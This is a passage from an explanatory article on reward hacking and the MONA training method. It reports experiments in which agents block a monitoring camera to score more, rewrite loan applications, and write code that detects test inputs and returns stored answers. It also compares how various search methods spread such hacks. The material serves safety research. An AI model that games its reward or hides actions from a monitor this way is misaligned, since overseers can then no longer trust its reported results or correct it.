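The third experiment was a simple simulation with no language model. An agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and pushed in both. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the approval very noisy, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but those with a suitable horizon still did well without blocking the camera.

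Whether the hack appeared depended on the basis for approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen model made from the rewritten applications, and the hack returned. Training still looked only one step ahead, but the later consequences of a rewritten application now affected its score through the approval.

Agents trained with MONA earn less measured reward, almost by design, and have difficulty learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For example, in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think it is better to watch for hacks and correct them.

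MONA also does not prevent a hack that takes only one step. The model in the programming experiment could still write code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. If the school's app could inflate the study log in one action, MONA would reward that action unless the overseer's approval counted against it.

### Search method, score and candidates

The MONA experiments isolate the effect of how far into the future the score counts rewards. Both methods used the same model and rewards, and differed only in how they credited actions for later rewards. Liu and colleagues did roughly the opposite. They kept the score and changed the search method, and every method still found many of the loopholes.

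The candidates matter at least as much as the selection method. As with the school's app, no method can select a candidate that tampers if none of them can. But if tampering is possible and is the easiest way to raise the score, any method that searches long enough will tend to find it.

Search methods differ in how quickly they make hacks common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a hack that always gets the top score. Best-of-16 returns a hack about 1.6% of the time, and this rate stays the same however many questions people ask, because the weights don't change. If each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of a hack, about half of all answers are hacks after ten rounds. Best-of-n is safer here because it applies less optimization and doesn't build on earlier hacks, but a large enough n removes much of that advantage.

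Evolution strategies are the main case in which the search method itself might reduce hacking. A better test would include some hacks that survive noise in the weights and some that don't, and compare the methods at the same proxy score. If the proposed explanation is right, evolution strategies should avoid only the hacks that don't survive the noise.
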